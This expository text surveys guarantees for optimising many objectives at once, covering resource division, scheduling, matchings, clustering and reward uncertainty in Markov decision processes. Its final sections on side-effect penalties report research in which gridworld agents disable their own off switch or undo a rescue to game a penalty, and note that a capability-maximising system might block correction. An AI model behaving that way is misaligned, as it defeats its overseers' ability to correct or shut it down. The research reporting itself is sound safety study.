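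The size of the collection depends on the imbalance I = best(Pₙ)/(n · best(P₁)), which is the highest achievable average share across the whole population divided by the highest share that everyone could have at once. Since aₖ more than doubles at each addition and rises by a factor of I in total, m is at most 1 + ⌈log₂ I⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. The guaranteed fraction is therefore at least 1/(2 + 2⌈log₂ I⌉), the explicit form that Goel and colleagues give.

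Maximising the smallest share guarantees 1/I, which is better when the imbalance is small:

| Imbalance I | Guarantee from maximising the smallest share | Guarantee from averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.045 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.024 |

In many problems the imbalance I is no larger than the number of people. Cho and Goel consider n connections in a network whose links can each carry one unit. The connections carry at most n units in total, and every connection can carry at least 1/n of a unit, so I is at most n.

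But the quantity I can also be exponentially large. *Fair Multi-agent Persuasion with Submodular Constraints* (Bai, Munagala and colleagues, 2025) constructs a case in which no allocation does much better than the factor n. With three people, one option gives each of them 1,000 units, another gives a million each to the second and third, and the last gives a billion to the third alone. Each option is best on one test and reaches at most 0.2% of the optimum on the others. The best lottery guarantees only about 0.334 of the optimum on every test. This is almost the same as having K options with nothing in common, even though all the objectives are symmetric and concave.

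### Why the logarithm cannot be removed

Goel and colleagues show that the guarantee must sometimes fall with the logarithm of I, with an example in which farmers share water from an aqueduct. The aqueduct holds one unit, and delivering one unit to farmer j uses j units because the rest leaks away. Sending all the water to farmer 1 gives the highest total, 1. If all n farmers receive the same amount, each gets 2/(n(n + 1)). The imbalance is therefore (n + 1)/2.

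The cheapest way to deliver a given list of amounts is to send the smallest to farmer n, the next smallest to farmer n − 1, and so on. The i-th smallest amount then costs n − i + 1 units of water for each unit delivered. It is also included in n − i + 1 of the sums P₁ to Pₙ. So those n sums add up to no more than the water used, which is at most 1. An allocation that obtains a fraction f of the optimum on every test must therefore satisfy

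f × (best(P₁) + … + best(Pₙ)) ≤ 1.

The optima add up to a large number. When k = n, the best sum is 1. When k = n − 1, sharing the water equally among the three cheapest farmers gives a sum of 1/3, and when k = n − 2, using the five cheapest gives 1/5. The series 1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + … grows like (ln n)/2, so f is at most roughly 2/ln n. Goel and colleagues state the bound as 2/(1 + ln I).

They also prove that, with a single budget constraint like this one, the best compromise obtains the same fraction on every test, so the best guaranteed fraction can be calculated exactly. It falls slowly, from about 0.23 for a thousand farmers to 0.13 for a million. Maximising the smallest share would guarantee only 0.002 for a thousand farmers, and maximising the total would guarantee 0.

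The guarantee is better when losses are milder. If n farmers receive 1/n, 2/n, ..., n/n of the water sent to them, the imbalance is only about 7.5 for a thousand farmers, and the formula guarantees at least 1/8. Goel and colleagues expect the imbalance to grow this slowly in many practical problems. No comparable bound holds for costs.

### The food example worked through

The earlier problem of two people sharing one unit of food shows how to use the tests to find a compromise. The first person gets utility y₁ = √x₁ from an amount x₁, and the second gets y₂ = √x₂/2 from x₂. Since x₁ + x₂ can be at most 1, the achievable utilities are those with y₁² + 4y₂² ≤ 1.

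With two people there are only two tests. The smaller utility is highest when the two utilities are equal, which requires 5y₁² = 1. Each utility is then 1/√5, or about 0.447, and the food is split (0.2, 0.8). The total utility is highest at (0.8, 0.2), where it is √5/2, or about 1.118.

In the best compromise the second person has the smaller utility, and the two fractions are equal:

y₂ / (1/√5) = (y₁ + y₂) / (√5/2).

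This simplifies to 3y₂ = 2y₁. Combined with the limit on food, it gives utilities of 0.6 and 0.4, which correspond to the food split of (0.36, 0.64) from earlier. Both fractions are 2/√5, or about 0.89, so by the theorem this compromise achieves at least 89% of the best score under every objective in the class. For example, an equal split of the food maximizes the geometric mean of the utilities, and the compromise achieves 98% of that maximum.

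The answer depends on what the two people already have. In a variation by Goel and colleagues, the utility functions are the same, but each person starts with one unit of food and only the improvement from the extra unit counts. The best compromise becomes about (0.47, 0.53), and the guaranteed fraction falls to about 0.80.

### When a single allocation is best for every objective

If the total is fixed and an equal division is feasible, that division is optimal for every objective in the class. More generally, a feasible allocation that every other feasible allocation majorizes is called a least-majorized element, and it has an approximation factor of 1.

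Such an allocation always exists when the constraints form a polymatroid. In a polymatroid, each group of people has a cap on its combined share, and the caps have diminishing returns. Adding a person to a group raises its cap by no more than adding the same person to a smaller group within it. Bai and colleagues give the example of an agency that divides a research budget while limiting what any one institution or field may receive.

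One can find the optimal allocation by raising everyone's share at the same rate. When a group reaches its cap, its members' shares stop rising and the others continue. If three institutions share 10 million dollars and the first may receive at most 2 million, they receive 2 million, 4 million and 4 million.

Diminishing returns ensure that if two groups have reached their caps, so has the group that combines them. So at every stage, the people who have stopped hold as much in total as any allocation could give them. They are also the poorest, so if k people have stopped, no allocation can give its k poorest people a larger total. People who stop at the same moment have equal shares, and the argument about equal steps used above covers the values of k in between.

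Researchers found this result several times. *Decreasing Minimization on Base-Polyhedra* (2022) traces it from Megiddo's work on network flows to Fujishige's general treatment around 1980, and notes that Dutta and Ray studied the same solution in game theory under the name "egalitarian allocation". *Discrete Decreasing Minimization, Part II* (2018) proves that a least-majorized allocation still exists when the caps are whole numbers and the goods are indivisible.

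The diminishing-returns structure has to hold for people's utilities, not just for the resource. The ways to freely divide one unit of food or water form a polymatroid. If everyone got the same utility from the same amount, with diminishing or constant returns, an equal split would be optimal for every objective. The food and water examples require compromises only because people differ in how much utility they get from the same amount.

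Bai and colleagues give an extreme case in which a policy selects one of n pairs of people. Selecting a pair uniformly at random gives everyone the same chance, so it is optimal for every objective that depends only on those chances. But when the objectives depend on people's utilities instead of their chances, they show that each person can be assigned a different value for being selected so that no policy can guarantee much more than 1/n of the best score.

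Schoot Uiterkamp (2024), in *A Characterization of Simultaneous Optimization, Majorization, and (Bi-)Submodular Polyhedra*, asks whether any other feasible sets have this property. Any set with a fixed total that contains the equal division does, so he considers a more general problem in which people already hold some amounts b and the allocation x must make x + b optimal for every objective. He proves that, among closed, bounded and convex sets, only those with a fixed total and diminishing-returns caps contain such an allocation for every b. For those sets, minimising the sum of the squares of the final holdings gives this allocation.

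For example, suppose the feasible allocations are (2, 2, 2), (0, 3, 3) and all mixtures of the two. The equal division is optimal if everyone starts with nothing. If they already hold (3, 0, 3), the final holdings range from (5, 2, 5) to (3, 3, 6). Apart from the order of the people, these are the two divisions above that cannot be ranked. The best mixture guarantees 0.9 of the optimum.

In battery scheduling, for example, the charging plans allowed by a battery's capacity and power limits have the required structure, so one plan both flattens a household's electricity use and minimises its peak. Schoot Uiterkamp points out that if charging wastes some energy, the plans no longer have this structure and the objectives can conflict.

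### Which disputes about values the result covers

Suppose an AI system's policy affects n people, and everyone agrees on how much each policy benefits each person but not on how to combine the benefits. Some want the highest total, some want to help the worst-off person as much as possible, and others want to give more weight to people who have less. If no policy gives anyone a negative benefit, the logarithmic bound applies to all these views at once, so nobody has to settle which is right.

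The class excludes views that favour inequality. For example, an objective that counts only the best-off person, such as the value of the single greatest achievement, is not concave. If a divisible resource benefits n people alike, an equal split obtains only 1/n of the best score under this objective. The class also excludes objectives that rise when resources are taken from the rich merely to reduce inequality, since these fall when somebody receives more.

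The result does not help with disagreement about what is good for a person. The writer who asks for feedback on a short story is the only person affected, so n = 1. No objective in the class then falls when that person's utility rises, so the policy with the highest utility is best for all of them. But the dispute was about whether utility means a better story or a greater willingness to keep writing, and majorization cannot settle that. If there are M rival accounts of everyone's good, a developer can find a good compromise policy for each and choose among these at random. By the reasoning behind the 1/K bound, this divides the guarantee by at most M.

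Symmetry also rules out disagreement about whose interests count more. If the specification set includes, for each person, an objective that counts only that person, then no division of a single resource guarantees more than 1/n of the optimum under every objective. The loss is limited if people dispute the weights on different people's utilities but agree that every weight is between 1 and W. A policy that guarantees a fraction f under equal weights then still guarantees at least f/W, because multiplying utilities by at most W cannot raise any objective in the class by more than a factor of W.

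Unequal weights are easier to handle when everyone accepts them. *Diversity as Majorization* replaces the equal division with any fixed target division, so a transfer counts as an improvement when it moves shares towards the target. Schoot Uiterkamp allows a separate scale for each person, which could reflect the size of the group that person represents. Both methods need one agreed set of weights, and the optimal allocation generally changes with the weights.

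Even equal weights require a common unit of utility. In the food example, doubling the second person's utilities would make the two people identical. An equal split would then be optimal for every objective, and the earlier compromise of (0.36, 0.64) would guarantee 0.85. Goel and colleagues accept that their method depends on comparing utilities between people. They cite a 1977 result by d'Aspremont and Gevers that a rule for combining utilities without such comparisons must follow one person's preferences.

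One way to apply the theorem to moral disagreement is to treat each person's satisfaction with the system's behaviour as their utility. The participants in OpenAI's survey who disagreed about political content would then be n people with different utilities, and the remaining question would be how to combine them. However, their rankings of replies don't provide a zero point or a common unit. Someone who thinks a reply is wrong also may not accept that only their satisfaction is at stake.

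## Which combinatorial problems allow a constant factor, and which do not?

Problems about the order in which people are served allow a constant factor. One order comes within a fixed factor of the best for every reasonable measure of waiting that treats people alike, however many people there are. Placing a fixed number of facilities and dividing work among machines of very different speeds do not allow a constant factor, because the best achievable factor can grow with the square root of the number of people or machines.

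### Why costs are harder than gains

The logarithmic bound for symmetric objectives covers gains, such as shares of a resource. Goel and Meyerson show with an example that no similar bound holds for costs. In their example, a planner may open two facilities to serve clients at three locations, a, b and c. Locations a and b are 1 km apart, and c is √n km from both, where n is the number of clients. One client lives at c, and the others live in equal numbers at a and b. With 10,001 clients, c is about 100 km away.

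| Facilities | Longest trip | Total distance |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 100 km | 100 km |
| a and c | 1 km | 5,000 km |

Minimizing the average distance leaves the worst-off client 100 times as far away as necessary, while minimizing the worst-off client's distance makes the total distance 50 times as large as necessary. Opening b and c, the only other choice, gives the same distances as opening a and c. Goel and Meyerson note that the conflict remains even if the planner can open fractions of facilities.

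Choosing between plans at random does not help much either. If the planner opens a and b with probability 0.34, and a and c otherwise, the client at c has an expected trip of 34 km and the expected total is about 3,300 km. Each figure is over 30 times its lowest possible value, and no other probability does much better. When the goal is to maximize a gain, a coin flip between two plans always keeps at least half of the best gain, but when the goal is to minimize a total, the wrong plan can add any amount to it.

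Most results on costs concern symmetric monotonic norms. The value of such a norm stays the same when people swap costs, never falls when somebody's cost rises, and doubles when every cost doubles. The norm of the sum of two lists of costs is also never more than the sum of their norms. Examples are the total, the largest cost, and the square root of the sum of squares. As with gains, n tests are enough. A solution is within a factor α of optimal for all these norms if, for every k from 1 to n, the sum of its k largest costs is within a factor α of the lowest possible.

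There is a weak guarantee that covers every cost problem. If d people bear costs, the solution x with the lowest sum of squares is within a factor √d of the best for every symmetric monotonic norm. Write ‖x‖ for the square root of the sum of squares, and let y be any rival solution. Then

max(x) ≤ ‖x‖ ≤ ‖y‖ ≤ √d · max(y),

total(x) ≤ √d · ‖x‖ ≤ √d · ‖y‖ ≤ √d · total(y).

For the sum of the k largest costs, similar reasoning gives a factor of √(k + d/k − 1), which is never more than √d. In the facility example, this rule picks a and c. The example also shows that no general guarantee can be better than about half of √d.

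### One order for every measure of waiting

Much better guarantees are possible when the quantities to minimize are waiting times. In *Balancing Notions of Equity*, Gupta, Moondra and Singh (2023) prove that in several such problems, a single solution is within a constant factor of the best for every symmetric monotonic norm. One schedule of jobs on a set of machines is within a factor of 4 for the times at which jobs finish, even if each job takes a different time on each machine. One tour from a fixed starting point is within a factor of 5.83 for the times at which it reaches each place. In the set-cover version, someone works through a list of sets, such as medical tests that each detect certain conditions. Each element waits until the first set that contains it, and one order of the sets is within a factor of 4 for these waiting times.

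Some loss is unavoidable, because one route can't always minimize both the last arrival and the total wait. Suppose a repairer on a straight road has one customer 1 km to the west and 1,000 customers in a town 4 km to the east. Going east first reaches the town after 4 km and the western customer after 9 km. Going west first reaches the western customer after 1 km and the town after 6 km. The last arrival is therefore 1.5 times as late as necessary if the repairer goes east first, and the total wait is about 1.5 times as long as necessary if the repairer goes west first. Gupta and colleagues cite a stronger lower bound of 1.78, by Farhadi, Toriello and Tetali.

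The losses they find for the other problems are smaller. For scheduling, an example with two machines and three jobs forces a loss of about 13% on either the average or the last finishing time. For set cover, they use a network that can be pictured as 24 corridors. Sixteen junctions form a ring, and a central hub connects to every second one. An inspector standing at a junction can check all the corridors that meet there.

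| Order | Steps to check everything | Sum of waiting times |
|---|---|---|
| The 8 junctions next to the hub | 8 | 108 |
| The hub, then the same 8 junctions | 9 | 96 |

Only those 8 junctions are enough to finish in 8 steps, so every order is at least 12.5% worse than the best on one of the two measures.

To prove that good solutions exist, Gupta and colleagues solve a series of growing subproblems and join the results. For schedules, with the shortest job taking one hour, the method works like this:

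1. Set a time limit of one hour and find the partial schedule that finishes as many jobs as possible within it.
2. Double the limit and do the same again, until some partial schedule finishes every job.
3. Run the partial schedules one after another, skipping any job that an earlier one has finished.

Suppose a rival schedule finishes 30 jobs by hour 5. The partial schedule with the 8-hour limit must finish at least 30 jobs, because the rival's first five hours fit within that limit. The earlier partial schedules take at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 hours, so the joined schedule finishes at least 30 jobs by hour 15, three times the rival's time. In general, if the rival takes time T, the first limit that is long enough is less than 2T. The earlier limits add up to less than 2T, so the factor is always below 4.

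The same argument works for any number of jobs. For every i, the i-th earliest completion time is less than 4 times the i-th earliest in any other schedule. Every symmetric monotonic norm of the completion times is therefore at most 4 times its value under any other schedule, so the method can be used without knowing which norm matters.

For tours, the traveller has to go back to the start after each trip, so a trip can delay later ones by twice its length. Suppose that each limit is θ times the one before, and that each stage delays later ones by at most γ times its limit. The factor is then at most

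θ · (1 + γ/(θ − 1)).

This is smallest at θ = 1 + √γ, where it equals (1 + √γ)². Schedules and set cover have γ = 1, which gives 4. Tours have γ = 2, which gives 3 + 2√2, or about 5.83.

### Why machine loads are different

A schedule also puts a load on each machine, or on the worker it stands for. Gupta and colleagues consider d identical jobs and d machines, one of which does a job in 1 hour while the others need √d hours. If d is 10,000, the slow machines need 100 hours per job. Giving each machine one job keeps the largest load at 100 hours, but the machines work almost a million hours in total. Giving every job to the fast machine cuts the total to 10,000 hours but raises the largest load to 10,000 hours too.

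No assignment in between does well on both. If the fast machine gets at least half of the jobs, its load is at least 5,000 hours, which is 50 times the lowest possible maximum. Otherwise the slow machines do more than 5,000 jobs, and the total is more than 500,000 hours, which is more than 50 times the lowest possible total. The best factor is therefore at least √d/2.

The method of growing limits still produces a schedule here, with good finishing times but much more total work than necessary. Until the limit reaches 100 hours, only the fast machine can finish any jobs. At 128 hours, a partial schedule can finish every job, but only by giving nearly all of them to slow machines. Every job is done within 255 hours, but the total work is more than 90 times the minimum. This happens because joining partial schedules bounds how late each job finishes, not how much work it takes.

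Load balancing allows a constant factor when each job takes equally long on every machine that can run it. Goel and Meyerson prove a factor of 2 for this case, even when jobs differ in size and some machines cannot run some jobs. The total load is the same in every assignment, so balancing the loads adds no work. Their proof first allows jobs to be split between machines, in which case one division is best for every norm. Going back to whole jobs adds at most one job to each machine's load. On any k machines, these extra jobs are no larger in total than the k largest jobs. Every assignment has to put those k jobs on at most k machines, so the sum of the k largest loads is at most twice the smallest possible. For identical machines, Gupta and colleagues cite a factor of 1.388 by Azar and Taub.

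A related problem is to cover the points of a network with a fixed number of trees, such as the routes of repair crews. *Approximate Minimum Tree Cover in All Symmetric Monotone Norms Simultaneously* (2025) gives an efficient algorithm whose solution is within a constant factor of optimal for every such norm at once. The solution has at most twice the lowest possible total length and at most four times the lowest possible maximum tree length. A constant factor is still possible when each tree must start from a particular depot. A stretch of network has the same length whichever crew covers it, just as the earlier jobs take equally long everywhere.

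### Matchings and clusterings

A matching is a set of pairs in which nobody appears twice. Suppose each possible pair has a value, and we must choose a matching knowing that a budget may later allow only its k most valuable pairs, where k is not yet known. Each k is then a separate objective. *Robust randomized matchings* (Matuschke, Skutella and Soto, 2017) describes a result by Hassin and Rubinstein that some matching obtains at least 1/√2, or about 71%, of the best possible value for every k. The matching with the largest sum of squared pair values achieves this.

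Suppose four people stand in a row and only neighbours can form pairs. The middle pair is worth √2, and each outer pair is worth 1. The middle pair is best for k = 1, but for k = 2 it is worth only 71% as much as the two outer pairs together. The outer pairs are best for k = 2, but for k = 1 only one of them counts, and it is worth 71% as much as the middle pair. So no single matching guarantees more than 71% of the best value for both k. Choosing between the two matchings with a coin flip guarantees 85% on average.

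Squaring the values is a compromise between two rules that each guarantee only half the optimum. Maximising the plain total picks the outer pairs even when the middle pair is worth 1.99, and so loses almost half at k = 1. Taking the most valuable pair first picks the middle pair even when it is worth 1.01, and so loses almost half at k = 2. Maximising the total of the squared values picks the middle pair only if it is worth more than √2, so neither loss exceeds a factor of √2.

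Matuschke and colleagues prove that a lottery can guarantee 1/ln 4, or about 72%, in any network. The proven improvement is small, but the upper limit they know of is the 85% in the example above. Their method scales all the values by the same random factor, then rounds each one down to a power of 2. When all values are powers of 2, the matching that puts the most valuable pairs first is best for every k. Adding a pair displaces at most two others, and any less valuable pair is worth at most half as much, so favouring valuable pairs loses nothing. Rounding keeps 1/ln 4 of each value on average, which gives the guarantee. If k is certain to be large, a fixed matching can do almost as well as the lottery.

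More surprisingly, correlation clustering also allows a constant factor. In this problem, every pair of items is marked as similar or dissimilar, and the aim is to group the items so that few pairs contradict their marks. An item's cost is the number of contradictions it is part of. The objective can be to minimise the total cost, the largest cost, or any Lp norm in between, which is the p-th root of the sum of the costs' p-th powers. *Simultaneously Approximating All ℓ_p-norms in Correlation Clustering* (Davies, Moseley and Newman, 2023) was the first to prove that one clustering can be within a constant factor of optimal for all Lp norms, with a constant of 6,348. *Simultaneously Approximating All Norms for Massively Parallel Correlation Clustering* (Cao, Li and Ye, 2024) reduces the constant to 63.3 and covers every symmetric monotonic norm.

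For example, suppose a hub is similar to 100 items that are all dissimilar to one another. Grouping the hub with just one item gives the lowest possible total of 99 contradictions, all of which involve the hub. To minimize the number of contradictions involving the worst-off item, the hub must be grouped with about half of the items. This lowers that number to 50 but raises the total to well over 1,000. The clustering with the lowest total is therefore also within a factor of 2 of the best possible result for the worst-off item. As the number of items around the hub grows, the best factor that a single clustering can achieve on both measures approaches 2.

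The general algorithm gives each pair of items a distance between 0 and 1, based on how many similar neighbours they share. These distances describe a fractional clustering in which, for every k, the sum of the k largest costs is within a factor of 12.66 of the optimum. A rounding procedure by Kalhan, Makarychev and Zhou turns this into actual groups and gives each item at most 5 times its fractional cost, so the combined factor is 63.3. The rounding works for all norms at once because its guarantee holds for each item separately.

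### What exists and what an algorithm can find

Proving that a good solution exists does not provide a practical way to find it. The growing-limits method must find the partial schedule that finishes the most jobs within a limit, and an exhaustive search for it can take exponential time. In the table, an algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. The last column gives a factor that no method can beat in every case, even with unlimited computing time.

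| Problem | Factor that always exists | Factor by an efficient algorithm | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule, finishing times | 4 | 8 | 1.13 |
| Tour, arrival times | 5.83 | 16 | 1.78 |
| Set-cover order | 4 | order log n | 1.125 |
| Fixed matching, all size limits | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Correlation clustering | 63.3 | 63.3 | 2 |
| Identical jobs, loads on d unlike machines | √d | √d | √d/2 |

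For schedules, an efficient algorithm can finish at least as many jobs as the best partial schedule if it is allowed twice the time limit. This doubles the factor from 4 to 8, though nobody has shown that the doubling is necessary.

The factor that an efficient algorithm can achieve for tours is in dispute. Gupta and colleagues cite a factor of 8 by Farhadi and colleagues, but Griesbach, Hommelsheim and Klimm (2026), in *Approximation Algorithms for Discounted Graph Search with Norm Objectives*, argue that its proof has a substantial gap. The proof requires, for every number k, a tree that connects k places and is no longer in total than the shortest path through k places. The paper it relies on shows how to find such trees efficiently only for some values of k. That leaves an older factor of 16 by Golovin and colleagues, who use trees that may be twice as long. Gupta and colleagues list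 a factor of 11.66 for an efficient version of their own method, but this seems to require the same trees. The existence factor of 5.83 is not affected, because its proof allows a search through every path. An algorithm that only has to minimise the total of the arrival times achieves a much better factor of 3.59.

Set cover has this gap because the longest wait is the number of sets needed to cover everything, and minimising that number is a classic hard problem. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always come within a constant factor of the minimum, and the best possible factor is of order log n. It is widely assumed that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. Most of the loss in set cover therefore comes from limited computing time, since being good for every norm at once accounts for at most a factor of 4.

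Finding the best compromise for a particular case can be hard even where a general guarantee is easy. Matuschke and colleagues report that computing the highest fraction that any matching guarantees in a given network is NP-hard. Maximizing the sum of the squared values quickly gives a matching that guarantees 71%, but a better one may exist.

In other problems, a fixed solution may have no guarantee. Max-Cut asks for a division of a network's points into two groups that puts as many connections as possible between the groups. In the simultaneous version, several networks share the same points, and the same division applies to all of them. Placing each point at random cuts every connection with probability 1/2, so a lottery over divisions guarantees each network at least half of its best value on average, however many networks there are. But with three points and three networks that each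 connect a different pair, any fixed division leaves at least one pair together, and that pair's network has no connections cut.

It can also be hard to tell whether a good fixed division exists. Suppose each network is a triangle on three of the points. A division has some value in every network exactly when no triangle lies entirely within one group. Deciding whether such a division exists is the set splitting problem, which is NP-hard. So unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any positive fraction of what the best fixed division achieves when the number of networks is unlimited.

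Robust submodular selection means choosing a limited number of items, such as sensor locations, to maximize the lowest of several objectives with diminishing returns. The earlier NP-hard problem of choosing items that include at least one from every group is a special case. So unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any positive fraction of what the best fixed choice achieves here either.

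### What makes a constant factor possible

A constant factor is often possible when one can combine solutions without much harm to anyone. Schedules and tours have this property because a short early stage delays everyone else only briefly. Facility placement lacks it only because the number of facilities is fixed. If the planner may open more, combining two placements never makes a trip longer, and in the three-location example a third facility reduces every distance to zero. Gupta and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that comes within a factor of just over 3 for every symmetric monotonic norm, but it opens on the order of log n times as many facilities. They cite a proof by Golovin and colleagues that a constant factor can require this many.

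It also helps if one order of priority suits every objective. When values are powers of 2, prioritizing the most valuable pairs determines the whole matching, whatever the size limit. But a shared order is not always enough. Gupta and colleagues show that if all processing times are powers of 2, every symmetric monotonic norm has an optimal assignment in which faster machines carry at least as much load as slower ones. Yet if the 100-hour machines in the example take 128 hours instead, the example barely changes and still has no good compromise. The same machine should carry the most load under every norm, but how much more it should carry depends on the norm.

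The conflict is also milder when the imbalance is limited. If the slowest machine takes at most W times as long per job as the fastest, spreading identical jobs as evenly as possible is within a factor W of optimal for every symmetric monotonic norm. This even spread would be optimal if all machines were as fast as the fastest, and their real speeds raise its loads by at most a factor of W. The bound does not depend on the number of machines.

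## What changes when the policy acts over time?

When a policy acts over many steps, a linear program still finds the best guaranteed fraction for a finite set of value specifications. That fraction depends largely on whether the system can undo its early choices and whether it learns the right specification before making choices it cannot undo.

### Policies as visit counts

Researchers usually model such tasks as Markov decision processes. At each step, the system is in some state and takes an action, which earns a reward and sets the probabilities of the next state. A value specification is a reward function r(s, a), which gives a number for each action a in each state s. A policy's value is its expected total reward, and later rewards often count for less. With a discount of γ = 0.99 per step, a reward t steps away counts for 0.99ᵗ of its full amount.

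There are usually far too many policies to list. A robot with 100 states and 4 actions in each has more than 10⁶⁰ deterministic policies, even if it always does the same thing in the same state. It is easier to describe a policy by its occupancy measure x(s, a), the expected number of times it takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted in the same way as later rewards. The policy's value under any reward function is then

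Σ x(s, a) · r(s, a),

which is linear in x. The achievable occupancies are the non-negative numbers that satisfy one conservation equation for each state s:

Σₐ x(s, a) = start(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) · x(s′, a′).

The left side counts visits to s. The right side adds the probability of starting in s to the discounted arrivals from every state s′ and action a′. These constraints define a polytope, a higher-dimensional polygon. Its corners correspond to deterministic policies, as *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (2026) notes for tasks of fixed length. Every other point also corresponds to some policy. Dividing x(s, a) by the sum of x over all actions in s gives that policy's probability of taking action a in s. *Efficient Global Planning in Large MDPs via Stochastic Primal-Dual Optimization* (2022) credits this approach to Manne (1960).

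For K non-negative reward functions, we can therefore find the best policy with the earlier linear program for the best lottery, using occupancies as the variables and adding the conservation equations as constraints. The robot's program has only 401 variables. The minimax identity still applies, so we can again use a weighting of the reward functions to prove that no policy does better. Because the program has only K constraints besides the conservation equations, at least one best policy randomises in at most K − 1 states.

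A lottery between two policies has the average of their occupancies, so a single policy that randomises as it acts can match the lottery's expected values. Averaging the two policies' action probabilities does not achieve this. Suppose a system passes two forks, and one policy always turns left while the other always turns right. A coin flip between the policies never produces a left turn followed by a right turn, but a policy that averages their action probabilities flips a coin at each fork and takes a mixed route half the time. The policy recovered from the average occupancy flips a coin at the first fork and turns the same way at the second.

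### Irreversible choices

Suppose a system passes H forks and can't turn back, so it ends at one of the 2ᴴ leaves of a binary tree. For each leaf, the specification set contains a reward function that gives 1 at that leaf and 0 everywhere else. By the earlier 1/K bound, with K = 2ᴴ, no policy can guarantee an expected reward above 1/2ᴴ. Flipping a fair coin at every fork achieves this bound.

Depth matters only because it increases the number of leaves that may hold the reward. If the designer has narrowed the candidates to three leaves, the best guarantee is 1/3 at any depth. If all the candidates share the same first 17 turns, only the last 3 turns matter and the guarantee is at least 1/8.

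If the system can turn back and only needs to reach the right leaf once, it can search the whole tree. With 3 levels of forks, this walk reaches the last of the 8 leaves after 25 steps, 22 more than the direct route. At a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the guaranteed fraction rises from 0.125 to 0.99²², or about 0.80. Turning back helps little when the tree is too large. With 10 levels, the same walk reaches the last leaf over 4,000 steps late, when the reward has lost practically all its value. Going straight to a random leaf is then better, although it guarantees only about 0.001.

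### Ten rooms

Reversibility also helps only with certain kinds of reward. Suppose a robot starts one step away from each of ten rooms and can walk between any two of them in one step. Any room may hold the goal, and the discount factor is 0.99 per step.

| What earns the reward | The robot's policy | Guaranteed fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the right room once | Visit all in a fixed order | 0.91 |
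| Reaching the right room once | Visit all in random order | 0.96 |
| Each step spent in the right room | Stay in a random room | 0.10 |
| The same, but the robot recognises the room on arrival | Search in random order, then stay | 0.96 |

If the robot visits the rooms in a fixed order, it reaches the last room nine steps later than necessary and gets only 0.99⁹ of the best value for that room. A random order does better because no room is always last. The expected fraction for every room is then the average of 0.99⁰, 0.99¹, …, 0.99⁹. No policy can improve on this, since the robot can enter at most one new room per step.

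If the robot gets reward for each step it spends in the right room, time in one room leaves less for the other nine. Its discounted time in the rooms has a fixed maximum, so at least one room gets no more than a tenth of that maximum. Even though the robot can undo every move, its guarantee is no better than if it had to choose one room permanently.

### When the right specification arrives later

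The robot in the last row does well because it finds out which specification is right while it can still act on it. A developer who corrects a reward function after seeing a system's mistakes provides the same kind of information. If the robot does nothing for 20 steps and is then told which room is right, it still obtains 0.99²⁰ of the best value, or about 0.82. Waiting in a random room raises this to 0.84. A system in the tree also loses value only to the delay if it can wait at the first fork until it learns which leaf is right. But if it has already passed 20 forks by then, it has less than a one in a million chance of still being on the right path.

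Suppose that no reward is negative, that the system learns the true reward function after D steps, and that it can then always return to its starting state within k steps. By returning and following the best policy from there, it obtains at least γᴰ⁺ᵏ of the best achievable value, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, a delay of 20 steps and a return trip of 10, this is 0.74. The guarantee holds for every non-negative reward function at once. Without the later information, no useful guarantee exists for so large a set of specifications.

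Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli prove a similar bound on regret in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020). If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the system can get from either of two states to the other within k steps, the best achievable total rewards from the two states differ by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). They add that a system often cannot return to its starting state, because parts of the environment change irreversibly.

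Waiting is not always the best use of the time before the correction. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, assume that designers can assign probabilities to the candidate reward functions. The best policy before the correction then trades off two quantities, the average reward it earns in the meantime and the average value it will still be able to achieve afterwards. If there is a fixed chance p of a correction at each step, the policy should act as if each state were worth

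(1 − p) × (average reward) + p × (average best achievable value).

The less likely a correction is, the more the policy should favour the average reward. This result assumes that the system cannot influence whether or when the correction comes. But Turner and colleagues warn that a system that tries to maximise its own future abilities might prevent people from correcting it.

### Methods that try to keep options open

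In 2019 and 2020, researchers proposed ways to preserve a system's options when nobody can list the candidate specifications. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced attainable utility preservation (AUP). The designer generates some auxiliary reward functions at random, and the system learns how much it could obtain under each. It then maximises its stated reward minus a multiple λ of a penalty, which they rescale to keep it comparable between situations:

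penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|.

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the highest total reward achievable under auxiliary function i after taking action a in state s, and "nothing" means taking no action for one step. The hope is that an action that hardly changes what the system can achieve under random reward functions will have similarly little effect on what it can achieve under the true one.

AUP was tested in five gridworlds, small games in which an agent moves between squares. The agent should avoid pushing a crate into a corner where it gets stuck, bumping into a person, and disabling its own off switch. It should also leave a moving pallet alone, and should not put a vase back on a conveyor belt after earning a reward for rescuing it.

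| Method | Tests failed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | Crate, person, off switch |
| Relative reachability, an earlier method that penalises making states harder to reach | Off switch, vase |
| AUP with a model that predicts several steps ahead | None |
| AUP without such a model | Off switch |
| AUP with comparison to the starting state | Off switch, pallet |
| AUP with comparison to never having acted | Vase |
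| AUP with a penalty for losses only | Off switch |

The failures show why the details of the penalty matter. Penalizing an agent only for reducing what it can achieve does not discourage it from disabling the off switch, because avoiding shutdown can let it achieve more. If the penalty compares the outcome with what would have happened had the agent never acted, the agent is penalized for as long as the rescued vase stays whole, so it puts the vase back on the belt to break. When λ, which sets the size of the penalty, was above 1, the agent never completed the task in tests where reaching the goal ended the game.

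Later tests gave mixed results. In 2020, Turner and colleagues tried AUP in SafeLife, a set of much larger games based on Conway's Game of Life, with a single auxiliary reward function that a neural network had learned from random exploration. Compared with ordinary learning, AUP reduced damage to bystander patterns by 72%, 25%, 37% and 61% on four tasks, although it earned less reward on one of them. AUP worked less well with four or eight auxiliary functions than with one, which surprised the researchers. This counts against the idea that AUP works by covering many possible specifications.

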